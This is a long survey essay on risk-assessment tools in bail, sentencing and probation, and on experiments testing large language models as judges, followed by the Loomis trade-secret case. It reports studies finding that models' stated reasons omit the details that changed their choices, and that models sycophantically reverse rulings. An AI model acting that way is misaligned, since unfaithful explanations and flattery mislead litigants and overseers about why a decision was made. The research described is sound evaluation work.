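This is good evidence that recommendations matter apart from the predictions behind them, but nobody observed whether they protected judges from blame. The recommendation came from a statute, and some judges may have followed it because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. Albright's revised paper omits the racial comparison from its main text, so the suggestion that judges felt less protected in racially mixed counties remains a hypothesis.

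*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Judges take a personal risk when they defy a recommendation to detain, and an election increases that risk. Recommendations can therefore make judges harsher or more lenient, depending on what the tool recommends and how much public scrutiny the judges face.

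A score can therefore affect defendants even if it adds no information, because judges can use it to justify decisions they were reluctant to defend alone. If the recommendation is biased, a judge can pass on that bias without believing the prediction.

### Virginia: judges with other aims

In 2002, Virginia adopted a risk score for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Officials wanted to send fewer low-risk people to prison, and judges could use the score to identify who might be suitable for another punishment. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reviewed the results from Virginia and Kentucky in a brief for the American Constitution Society. They found little effect on incarceration in either state and wide variation in how judges used the tools.

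*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) compares sentencing before and after the reform. Judges responded to the score by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But these changes largely offset each other, and the researchers could not detect any reduction in incarceration or improvement in public safety.

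Youth accounts for part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores. But judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider a 19-year-old less blameworthy than a 40-year-old who has done the same thing. In a 2019 draft, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were systematically more lenient with young defendants than the scores suggested. A judge could know that a young defendant was likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence unjust, so these decisions were not necessarily prediction errors, though a statistician might record them that way.

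This objection also weakens the evidence from the New York simulation. A model can predict missed hearings better than judges partly because judges also have other aims. New York's bail law gives them less room for those aims than a sentencing law would, so the objection is weaker there, but better predictions in a simulation still don't necessarily mean more just decisions.

An early abstract of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) describes racial disparities both in Virginia's risk scores and in how judges applied them. Judges were more likely to follow the score's recommendation of leniency when the defendant was white. A race-blind audit of the formula could have identified the disparity in the scores but not the disparity in how judges applied them, which appears only in sentencing decisions. Correcting the formula would not necessarily remove that second disparity.

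### Dane County: a randomised trial

Before-and-after studies always leave some doubt about what else changed. Researchers including Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and Eli Ben-Michael avoided this problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. They tested the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risks of missing court and of new criminal activity on six-point scales and adds a flag for violence. It uses nine factors, mainly criminal history but also age, and leaves out race and gender.

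*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how court staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The assessment included the scores and a recommendation on whether to impose cash bail or release the person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

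In an analysis of 1,891 first arrests, the risk-score printout made little overall difference to judges' decisions, to racial differences in those decisions, or to what arrestees did afterwards. There was some sign that it widened a difference between men and women, with judges becoming stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky. The trial makes a large increase in racial disparity unlikely in that county, but a sample of this size can miss modest effects, so it does not prove that the tool was racially neutral in practice.

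The researchers then asked whether the tool had improved judges' decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) counts cash bail as a mistake if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a mistake if the person goes on to misbehave. Nobody can see what a person given cash bail would have done without it. Random assignment partly solves this problem, because the two halves of the trial should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Suppose each half has 1,000 people. If 600 people got a signature bond and behaved well in the half where judges saw the printout, and 620 did in the other half, then judges with the printout must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on about 20 more people. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing how many such mistakes there were in either half.

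In Dane County, judges who saw the risk-score recommendations were no more accurate than judges who did not. The recommendations alone generally did worse than the judges, and they called for unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white arrestees than for white ones. This bias had no clear effect on racial disparity in the judges' decisions, because judges did not simply adopt the recommendations.

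One county's results are not enough to generalise from, particularly since the trial may have influenced how its judges behaved. A judge who sees printouts in half of all cases might learn which factors produce a favourable score and apply the same reasoning to the other half, which would make the tool's measured effect too small. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County decisions to simulate such problems. It divides the cases among additional invented judges and varies how they respond to the scores, which changes the estimated effect. Randomising cases rules out many rival explanations, but it cannot show how a judge would behave after using the tool in every case for years.

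### Prison and probation tools

Scores also affect people after sentencing, often with less judicial involvement. In US federal prisons, the PATTERN tool sorts prisoners into risk categories. Prisoners in the minimum and low categories can ordinarily use credits from prison programmes to leave early, while those in higher categories must meet additional requirements. The First Step Act, the 2018 law that led to the tool, requires regular official reviews of it.

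The National Institute of Justice's 2021 review found that PATTERN overpredicted general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners, and underpredicted violent reoffending for some minority groups. These are failures of calibration, so they are harder to dismiss than the difference in COMPAS's false positive rates. A mistaken risk category can also directly lengthen a prisoner's stay, with no judge to correct the error or make it worse.

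In England and Wales, prison and probation staff use a system called OASys. Ministry of Justice research published in 2015 found that OASys predicted reoffending more accurately for white offenders than for several minority groups. Lower accuracy means the scores are worse at separating people who will reoffend from people who will not. The finding does not show whether the scores are too high or too low, or how probation officers and courts use them.

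*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid on a 2025 investigation, found a more basic fault in OxRec, which the Dutch probation service used about 43,500 times a year when it advised prosecutors and courts. OxRec estimates a person's chance of reoffending within two years from 13 characteristics, such as age, sex and drug use. Its weights come from data on Swedish prisoners between 2001 and 2009.

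The inspectors found that the service had never used OxRec correctly since introducing it in 2018. The software had swapped the formulas for detained people and everyone else. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 and treated everyone as if they had no severe mental illness. The inspectors ran all possible combinations of answers through the tool with and without its faults, and compared the resulting risk categories:

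| Category given by the faulty tool | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

These percentages come from computer simulations. The inspectors did not establish how many actual defendants received the wrong category, or examine whether the errors changed the probation service's advice or a court's decision. Swapping the formulas raised estimates for people not in detention and lowered them for detainees.

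#### Possible ethnic bias in OxRec

OxRec's designers had included migration background as an input. To avoid distinguishing people by ethnicity, the Dutch service gave everyone 30.75 per cent of the weight for having a migration background, because that was the share of migrants in the Swedish data. This removes the direct difference in scores, but two other inputs, a neighbourhood score and income, can still act as proxies for ethnicity. The inspectors concluded that the service had not met the legal conditions for using them.

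The probation service had argued that the neighbourhood score changes the predicted risk by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. If that is right, the tool would lose little accuracy without the score, which is a good reason to leave it out. The inspectors also recommend retraining OxRec regularly, which should improve its predictions but could also make the neighbourhood score a stronger proxy for the missing migration background.

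The service's staff were supposed to form their own judgement, and they agreed with OxRec in 78 per cent of cases. This figure cannot show how much OxRec influenced them, since they might have reached the same conclusions without it. But they were under pressure to agree. They saw OxRec's result just before entering their final assessment, and they had to justify any departure from it. A training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. Of the five employees the inspectors interviewed, some said OxRec could be decisive when they were in doubt, while others said they felt able to depart from it.

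The service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. The responsible minister wrote to parliament that the service had corrected the swapped formulas the previous autumn and would investigate possible discrimination (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026). The service intends to reintroduce the tool after improving it. In written answers published later by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the government said that OxRec does not directly distinguish people by race or ethnicity but might discriminate indirectly.

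According to the letter, it is also impossible to work out afterwards whether the errors changed any advice, because nobody can reconstruct the human judgement involved. Courts could avoid this problem in future by having staff record their own assessment before seeing the score. Inspectors could then compare that assessment with the final advice to see how often the tool had changed someone's mind, and for whom.

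### Why simulated gains disappear

In the New York simulation, an algorithm would have greatly reduced either missed hearings or detention. The tools used in Kentucky and Virginia had much smaller benefits, and judges in Dane County made no better decisions with a tool than without one. These tools were simpler than the New York algorithm, so the comparison is not exact. But even with better software, judges' ability to override it would remain a problem.

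Overrides would help if judges knew relevant facts that the tool did not. A judge might learn in court that a defendant has just found stable housing. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether bail judges use such information well. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining judges did better than the algorithm, so banning overrides would make some decisions worse.

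Judges can also follow only a tool's recommendations to release people, or only its recommendations to detain them. The tool's predictions are just as accurate in either case, but it doesn't produce the promised result. Suppose a tool would detain 100 people whom judges would have released, 50 of whom would miss court, and release 100 people whom judges would have detained, 20 of whom would miss court. If judges follow every recommendation, there are 30 fewer missed hearings and the jail population stays the same. If they follow only the recommendations to release, there are 20 more missed hearings. If they follow only the recommendations to detain, the jail holds 100 more people.

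Many judges given a risk tool do not follow it at all. Studies often assume without evidence that people rely on scores uncritically, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of research on judges who resisted a recidivism tool. Judges differ widely in how closely they follow recommendations, and they treat different types of defendants inconsistently. The research attributes some of this resistance to the organisations in which judges work. Changing the software alone will therefore not make a tool's effect consistent.

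These findings support premise 2 more strongly for scores than for courts. Scores or recommendations in Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County were less favourable to Black or non-white defendants, although some of that gap may reflect real differences in risk. Dane County's trial found little effect on racial disparity in judges' decisions, but in Kentucky the disparity in bail grew by more than the scores alone would explain. Even with a perfectly accurate score, Kentucky's judges could have produced that increase by following it more in some counties than in others.

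Re and Solow-Niederman's firm version of Premise 2 is therefore too strong for advisory tools. Their concern fits PATTERN better, because its risk category largely determines whether a prisoner can use credits to leave early. Their concern would also fit Crootof's tiered model, where humans hear only the appeals. A tiered court would lose judges who apply the same score unevenly, but also judges like those in Dane County, who did not adopt the tool's unnecessary recommendations of cash bail.

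## What tests of language models as judges have found

Researchers have to find a large language model's bias by giving it cases and recording what it decides. Unlike a risk score, whose formula shows how much each input counts, the model reads the whole case file, and nobody can look up the weight it gives to a defendant's name or grammar.

The bias can also come from outside the courts, because legal records are only a small part of a language model's training text. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested models on Chinese criminal cases and found that facts Chinese judgments rarely mention, such as a person's sexual orientation, could change the sentences the models gave. The models probably did not learn this from court files, so removing all bias from those files would not necessarily remove it from the models.

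After a model's initial training, developers often adjust its behaviour by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. This can teach the model to avoid openly prejudiced statements while leaving the prejudice in its decisions. In the best-known study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in African American English and in standard American English and asked them to judge the speaker. The models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models described African Americans fairly positively when the text named their race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect indicated it. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers had trained with human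 feedback.

The associations persist in newer models. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that models from ten institutional and national settings still link African American English with words such as "shady" and "aggressive". It measured the probabilities models give to words, not decisions about people. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also measured stereotypes and left their effect on real decisions to later work. The evidence that dialect changes a verdict therefore still comes mainly from the 2024 experiment. If dialect does affect verdicts, deleting race from a file will not help much, because the file will still contain the defendant's own words.

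Unlike a risk score, a language model gives reasons, but they may leave out what influenced its decision. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models chose the better of two pieces of writing after researchers had added irrelevant details, such as where a text came from or when it was written. These details often changed the choice, but the models' explanations seldom mentioned them. Cues about ethnicity made almost no difference, which is somewhat reassuring. The models were grading answers and stories, not deciding cases, but a litigant who reads a model's ruling has the same problem, because the stated reasons can be sensible without explaining the result.

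### Changing one fact

Most researchers test a model's decisions rather than its stated reasons, which are unreliable. They take a case file, change one fact that should make no legal difference, such as the defendant's sex, and compare the model's decisions. Real sentencing data do not allow as clean a comparison because two real defendants always differ in more than one way.

Hu and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on legal cases. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and a list of 65 characteristics of the defendant, the victim, the court and the lawyers, with 161 possible values between them. Swapping these into the files produced 177,100 versions. For some crimes the researchers left out characteristics that the law treats as relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They then asked 16 models for a sentence and estimated the effect of each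 change with a regression:

ln(sentence + 1) = γ + α × (changed fact) + (a constant for each case) + error

The sentence is measured in months. The constant accounts for everything else about the case, so α measures only the effect of the changed fact. If α is 0.05, the change adds about 5 per cent to the sentence, or two months to a 40-month sentence.

The researchers tested 96 values for each model. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, about five of these should pass by chance, but the probability of 12 or more doing so is below 1 per cent. By this standard, 14 of the 15 models in the main test were systematically biased.

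The defendant's wealth significantly affected sentences in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age did in only one. Where the defendant's sex or household registration mattered, women generally got shorter sentences and people registered in rural areas tended to get longer ones. Both patterns match earlier research on human decisions, as premise 2 of the entrenchment argument predicts. Court level was among the characteristics with the most bias. Higher courts hear more serious cases, so a model could learn to associate higher courts with severity even when the crime is the same.

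Models whose sentencing was closer to that of real judges also showed more bias. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a downside of learning from judges. That may be right, but a more erratic model also produces noisier results, which make bias harder to detect. Some of the less accurate models may have been just as biased while failing fewer tests.

All the models were poor at sentencing. On average they missed the real sentence by about 65 months, and the typical error was more than twice the length of the real sentence. Most were small or medium-sized models without extended reasoning, although the one DeepSeek reasoning model in the study was not noticeably fairer. The count of significant results shows that the bias is systematic but doesn't measure its size, since a model could fail the test on many characteristics while adding only a few days for each.

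### Bias and instability

A model can also give different answers to the same question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on real disputes and put each one repeatedly to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. They set the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to zero. The models still sometimes named different winners for the same question.

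This random variation is not bias against a group. A model that gave every defendant two or four years at random would treat everybody badly without favouring men or women. In Hu and colleagues' measure of inconsistency, changing a fact changed the sentence in roughly 15 to 18 per cent of cases, but some of those sentences would have changed if the researchers had asked the same question again. Only the regressions, which test for a shift in one direction, separate bias from random variation.

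*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction outside the courtroom. Adding race and gender to a scenario shifted GPT-4.1's answer by 3.85 logits on average, enough to turn a 50 per cent chance of "yes" into 98 per cent. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B shifted by 1.34 logits, enough to reach 79 per cent. These averages measure the size of the shifts but not their direction, so much of the movement could be noise. A second analysis found that answers were systematically more positive for some groups than for others, which shows that part of the movement was not noise.

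Running a case many times and taking the majority answer is an easy way to make a model's rulings more stable, but it can also amplify the model's bias. Suppose that in a close case a single run convicts a man 55 per cent of the time and a woman, on identical facts, 45 per cent of the time. A court that took the majority of 101 independent runs would convict the man with a probability of about 84 per cent and the woman with a probability of about 16 per cent. The rulings would look more consistent, but the gap between the man and the woman would have grown from 10 percentage points to about 68.

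### Adam and Eve in a Czech divorce

Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, tested whether a parent's sex affects the advice language models give about custody. They wrote a realistic divorce case and asked GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 how the parents should divide their time with the children under Czech law, which is neutral between mothers and fathers. One version called the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent1 and Parent2. In each version, the researchers gave one parent or the other one of nine problems, such as drug use or violence. They ran every combination 20 times and got 2,494 usable answers.

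Averaged over the nine problems, every model gave Eve more time when the problem was hers than it gave Adam when it was his. The gap was 3 percentage points for Llama, 4 for GPT-5 nano, 8 for Gemini and 18 for Claude Haiku. These are some of Claude Haiku's answers, as the average percentage of time for the parent with the problem:

| Problem | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
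| Violence towards the other parent | 27 | 68 | 29 | 30 |
| Violence towards the children | 8 | 67 | 3 | 3 |
| Controlling the children's contacts | 35 | 60 | 37 | 38 |
| Moving the children away without consent | 29 | 70 | 34 | 65 |
| Intravenous drug use | 19 | 5 | 19 | 10 |

If the first two rows are correct, they are alarming, because the model gave a violent mother about two-thirds of the parenting time. But the result may be partly a data error. If the software sometimes recorded Adam's share as Eve's, a true answer of 32 per cent for Eve would appear as 68, and 40 would appear as 60. Those true answers would be close to what the model gave everyone else. The researchers generally did not keep the full text of successful answers, so the stored results cannot show whether the shares were swapped.

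In the row on moving away, Parent2 also did far better than Parent1 when no names were used. In both versions, the second parent had taken parental leave and earned less, which could have suggested a mother or simply the children's main carer. For Llama, too, the names seem to have mattered little, because Parent2 did slightly better on average than Eve. Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and ran no tests of statistical significance.

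Experiments that did not use legal cases have had similar results. *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a test of ten models, including GPT-5.4, on 1,298 personal conflicts. The models blamed men more than women for matched misconduct. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on 550 sentences, each rewritten in 27 ways, and found that changing only the gender or pronoun could alter their moral verdicts. Together with the shorter sentences given to women in the Chinese cases, these results make leniency towards women one of the better-supported findings about these systems. They also show that the bias can disadvantage a group other than the one people usually worry about.

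### The party with the better advocate

A judge should listen to argument without simply rewarding whoever argues best. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups decided between them. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if its skill made no difference. Their measure is

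p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins in n trials. An advocate that wins 75 of 100 gives a p of 0.25, and one that wins them all gives 0.5.

Better advocates won more often under every judge model. The stronger advocate won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time, depending on the judge, in contests that usually paired the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, with the weakest, GPT-4o. Its win rate was highest when DeepSeek's chat model was the judge, and between about 65 and 80 per cent when the judge was one of the large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1).

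A model may be hard to sway because it cannot tell the arguments apart. This seems to have been true of GPT-5 nano set to minimal reasoning. It was among the hardest models to sway, but when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, it changed its ruling in 58 per cent of the hard cases they tested. Random rulings would have changed in 50 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its ruling in 11 per cent of cases, GPT-5.1 in 14 to 17 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16 to 18 per cent.

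Some of this inconsistency was a steady preference for either the first or the second party. Mistral's small model, for example, chose the first party only 35 per cent of the time. Much of it was plain instability, since most models were far more consistent when they decided the same cases repeatedly without any arguments.

Suttle and Lillis also tested one-sided persuasion by letting a model decide a case and then giving it an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, switched in 11 per cent of trials when given only the argument, and in 55 per cent when also given its own earlier answer. They attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. A court that let only one party reply to a draft ruling would risk the same problem. Having two opposing parties largely neutralises it, because the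 model cannot agree with both.

A judge can legitimately be moved by an argument that is better in law. Advocates did slightly better when the researchers gave them the points that lawyers had raised in the real case, so legal content had some effect. But the judge models consistently rated GPT-4o the weakest advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments rated it weakest. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are also a weak standard.

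If richer litigants can buy better advocacy, they will win more often before a judge that is easily persuaded, whichever side they argue. This disparity can arise without any reference to race or sex. The same is true of human judges, but Suttle and Lillis did not test any, so it is unclear whether human or AI judges are worse in this respect. Cheap AI advocates could narrow the gap between richer and poorer litigants if both sides used equally good ones.

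### Simulated jurors

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), a study of juries, used the most recent models of any of these legal experiments. Wu had GPT-5.4 write 500 contestable American criminal cases, which a practising lawyer checked. Each case had two possible defendants, one who fitted a common stereotype and one who went against it. Twenty models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played jurors with assigned backgrounds and political views. Wu collected 432,000 decisions, some made with a statement from the defendant and some without. A human expert had ranked the possible verdicts by severity from 0 to 15.

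The statement left between 68 and 86 per cent of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. When it did change verdicts, it often made them harsher, and the average verdict became harsher in 15 of the 20 models. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt, as human jurors have done in psychological studies.

Shared background mattered more than emotion or remorse. Wu gave each juror an ideology score from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal) and each defendant a score for which kind of juror would sympathise, then multiplied the two to measure their fit. A defendant at +3 has a fit of 12 with a juror at +4 and −12 with a juror at −4. In most models, a statement helped a defendant more when the fit was better, and a better fit did not significantly reduce its effect in any model. Conservative jurors gave harsher verdicts than liberal ones.

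This is weak evidence that the models themselves are biased. Wu told each one to play a person with particular politics, and a model that plays a strict conservative convincingly should be harsher. The experiment shows that models have learned an idea of how such people judge, which may be accurate or a caricature. Wu mainly compared the results with published research, not with the decisions of human jurors in the same 500 cases. The experiment still has a practical use, because some trial lawyers already rehearse cases on simulated juries. If the simulation exaggerates how jurors respond to people like themselves, lawyers may choose jurors and arguments based on that exaggeration.

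### Where models did better than people

Bias in a model is an argument against using it only if the alternative is less biased. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, compared five models with published results for humans on the tendency to think better of people merely because they are victims, and on the halo effect, in which prestige influences unrelated judgments. Liu adapted the scenarios from earlier research and changed the details to keep models from recognising them.

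| Effect of the irrelevant fact | People | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ChatGPT 5 Instant | ChatGPT 5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral rating of a student after a classmate broke her iPad (9-point scale) | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.5 | +1.9 | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| Damages against a prestigious company, as a multiple of those against an ordinary one | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
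| Sentence for a doctor compared with a receptionist, same theft (months) | +8 | no answer | +13 | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| Likelihood of a death sentence when the expert witness comes from Ohio State instead of Yale (10-point scale) | +1.5 | no answer | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.6 |

The models generally did better on prestige and worse on victims. The clearest improvement is in the last row, where Yale had a much smaller effect on every model that answered than on people. Liu also reports that models, unlike people, did not rate a sexual assault victim lower if she had first consented and then changed her mind. The evidence for this is much weaker, because only the two ChatGPT models rated both kinds of victim. Both gave each the maximum of 9, so the scale could not show whether they would have rated either kind higher.

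Each average comes from just ten runs, and the runs varied widely. Gemini's awards for what should have been the same discrimination claim ranged from $20 million to $325 million. A model can have a smaller average bias than people and still be much less predictable for an individual litigant. The human figures also come from different experiments and, for the company, from real cases.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had already run on 31 US federal judges. The judges heard a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges were influenced by sympathy but not by precedent. GPT-4o, like law students tested earlier, was influenced by precedent but not by sympathy. Posner and Saran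 tried various prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, but none worked.

GPT-4o was the better judge by the standards of codified justice, under which a sympathetic life story should not decide whether a conviction follows the law. Someone who values equitable justice could say that the human judges had noticed something the precedents missed. The same difficulty arises with Virginia's judges, who were more lenient to young offenders than the risk score indicated. A test may count mercy as bias, and a model that lacks mercy will be fairer in some cases and only less compassionate in others. Posner has not concluded that models should take over. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in UChicago Law's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he argued that they already influence legal decisions but are unlikely to replace human judges soon.

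The finding that sympathy did not sway GPT-4o may not hold for other models or other tasks. Wu's simulated jurors, which were told to act as ordinary people with political views, did respond to who the defendant was. A developer or a court can therefore change how a model judges by giving it a different role, which is far easier than changing a human judge's temperament.

### From mock cases to real courts

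In all these experiments the model decided alone, usually from a written summary. Courts that use language models mostly have a person review the draft, and the Dane County trial showed that a biased recommendation need not produce a biased decision. Testing the model alone cannot show whether reviewers would remove its bias or accept its drafts more readily for some litigants than for others, as Kentucky's judges did with risk scores.

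The case files also differ from those in a real dispute. Hu and colleagues took their facts from judgments written after the verdict. Wu points out that in such documents a judge has already decided what happened. Wu's own cases avoid this problem but are fictional. To test a characteristic that judgments do not normally mention, a researcher has to add it, which may itself suggest that it matters. For example, a human reader would wonder why a burglary file mentioned the defendant's sexual orientation.

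A test that changes only one fact can also miss bias. Poor and rich defendants differ in their addresses, jobs, lawyers and ways of speaking. A model might ignore a line that describes the defendant as poor but still respond to the combination of these differences. The test would then find no bias, even though poor defendants would receive longer sentences in a real court.

These legal experiments are also limited by the age of their models, none of which was released in the second half of 2026. Among the models that Hu and colleagues tested, newer ones were not significantly less biased, and larger ones were no fairer. In Suttle and Lillis's tests, the large commercial models changed their rulings less often than most of the small ones when the order of the parties changed. Newer models may well rule more consistently, but they would still need to be tested for bias, particularly since a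 more consistent model will apply any bias it has more reliably.

If a court's drafting tool gives longer sentences in mock cases when a file says "rural" instead of "urban", the court has reason to reject it before it affects a real defendant. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the tool is safe, and mock cases can't show how large the disparity would be in practice. To measure that, a court would have to give judges the tool's output in a random half of real cases, as Dane County did.

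## Whether automated decisions are harder to challenge

A test that exposes bias helps a litigant only if someone can run it on the system used in the case and a court will act on the result. According to premise 3 of the entrenchment argument, criticism will weaken once software helps to decide cases, either because people cannot criticise it effectively or because they no longer want to. Whether they can is shown by the formal channels of challenge, which include access to the system, reasons for the decision, appeals, lawsuits and independent research.

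### The secret formula in *Loomis*

The leading American case began with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report, which gives the judge background on a defendant, included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge still cited them, along with other reasons, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

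Loomis argued that he could not check the scores because Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret. Wisconsin defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, so earlier rulings had given them access to their presentence reports. Writing for the state's Supreme Court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Bradley (2016) rejected the argument. Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, and he could argue that the answers were wrong or that other facts mattered more. The trial judge had seen no more of the assessment than he had. That made the hearing even-handed, but neither of them could have seen a fault in the formula.

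The secrecy also affected what the Supreme Court could decide. Loomis objected that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with other men. The court did not establish which account was right, but held that using sex was acceptable because it made the tool more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. They had also refused a brief from Northpointe.

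The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Presentence reports with COMPAS scores must warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, not individuals, that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders' risk too high.

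The ruling cites an investigation of COMPAS that ProPublica had published only seven weeks earlier. Public criticism therefore reached the state's highest court quickly, which counts against a strong version of premise 3. But the criticism led only to a warning, and a judge who reads that some studies have raised questions about race still doesn't know whether the score in front of them is too high, or by how much.

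Loomis lost because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. Other defendants who want to show that a score made a difference will usually have the same problem, since the best evidence is the word of the judge who imposed the sentence. Judges may also be wrong about what influenced them. In Kentucky, recommendations changed bail decisions even where they added almost nothing to what judges already knew.

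The US Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on the case and then declined to hear it, according to the legal blog Written Description (2017). The Wisconsin ruling therefore stands, though it binds only Wisconsin's courts.

### An error that a prisoner could prove

Bradley's reasoning assumes that defendants can protect themselves by checking the answers that go into a score. Glenn Rodríguez did check, and it did not help him. In *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), Rebecca Wexler, then working on criminal defence cases in New York, describes his case. Rodríguez had been in prison for 26 years for his role, at 16, in a fatal armed robbery, and had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the parole board denied him parole, partly because of a high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

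The staff member who completed Rodríguez's assessment had answered yes to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have notable disciplinary issues. He could see that this answer was wrong, but because the weights were secret, he could not tell whether it had affected his score. He found out by comparing his results with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his on everything except question 19. When staff reassessed another prisoner and changed that answer from yes to no, the man's score fell from 8 to 1.

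The prison's rehabilitation coordinator then agreed in writing that the answer should change. Nobody changed it, and Rodríguez went before the board again in January 2017 with the old score.

Some of this was ordinary bureaucratic failure, which an open formula would not have fixed. But publishing the weights would have let Rodríguez show at once how much the mistake mattered. He could do so without them only because he had been in prison long enough to know people who would show him their results. Such mistakes are probably common. Rudin and colleagues point out that staff enter much of the COMPAS data by hand, which leaves many chances for typing errors and missing answers.

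### Trade secrets as a legal choice

The law allowed Northpointe to keep its formula from defendants. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (Stanford Law Review, 2018), Wexler counts at least 21 American states whose evidence rules include a trade secret privilege. Ordinarily, a defendant who wants to see evidence has to show that it is probably relevant. If the evidence is privileged, the defendant often has to convince the judge that it could be *necessary* to the defence, which is hard to do without having seen it.

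The most serious examples involve software that analyses evidence of guilt. In Pennsylvania, Michael Robinson faced a possible death sentence after a program called TrueAllele matched his DNA to a bandanna found near a double murder. His lawyers asked for the source code, but the judge refused, partly because the developer might stop testifying for the prosecution if he had to disclose it. The jury acquitted Robinson anyway. A California appeals court had also protected TrueAllele's code in a criminal case in 2015, as the ABA Journal's *Trade-secret claims hide details of technology that sends criminal defendants to jail* reports.

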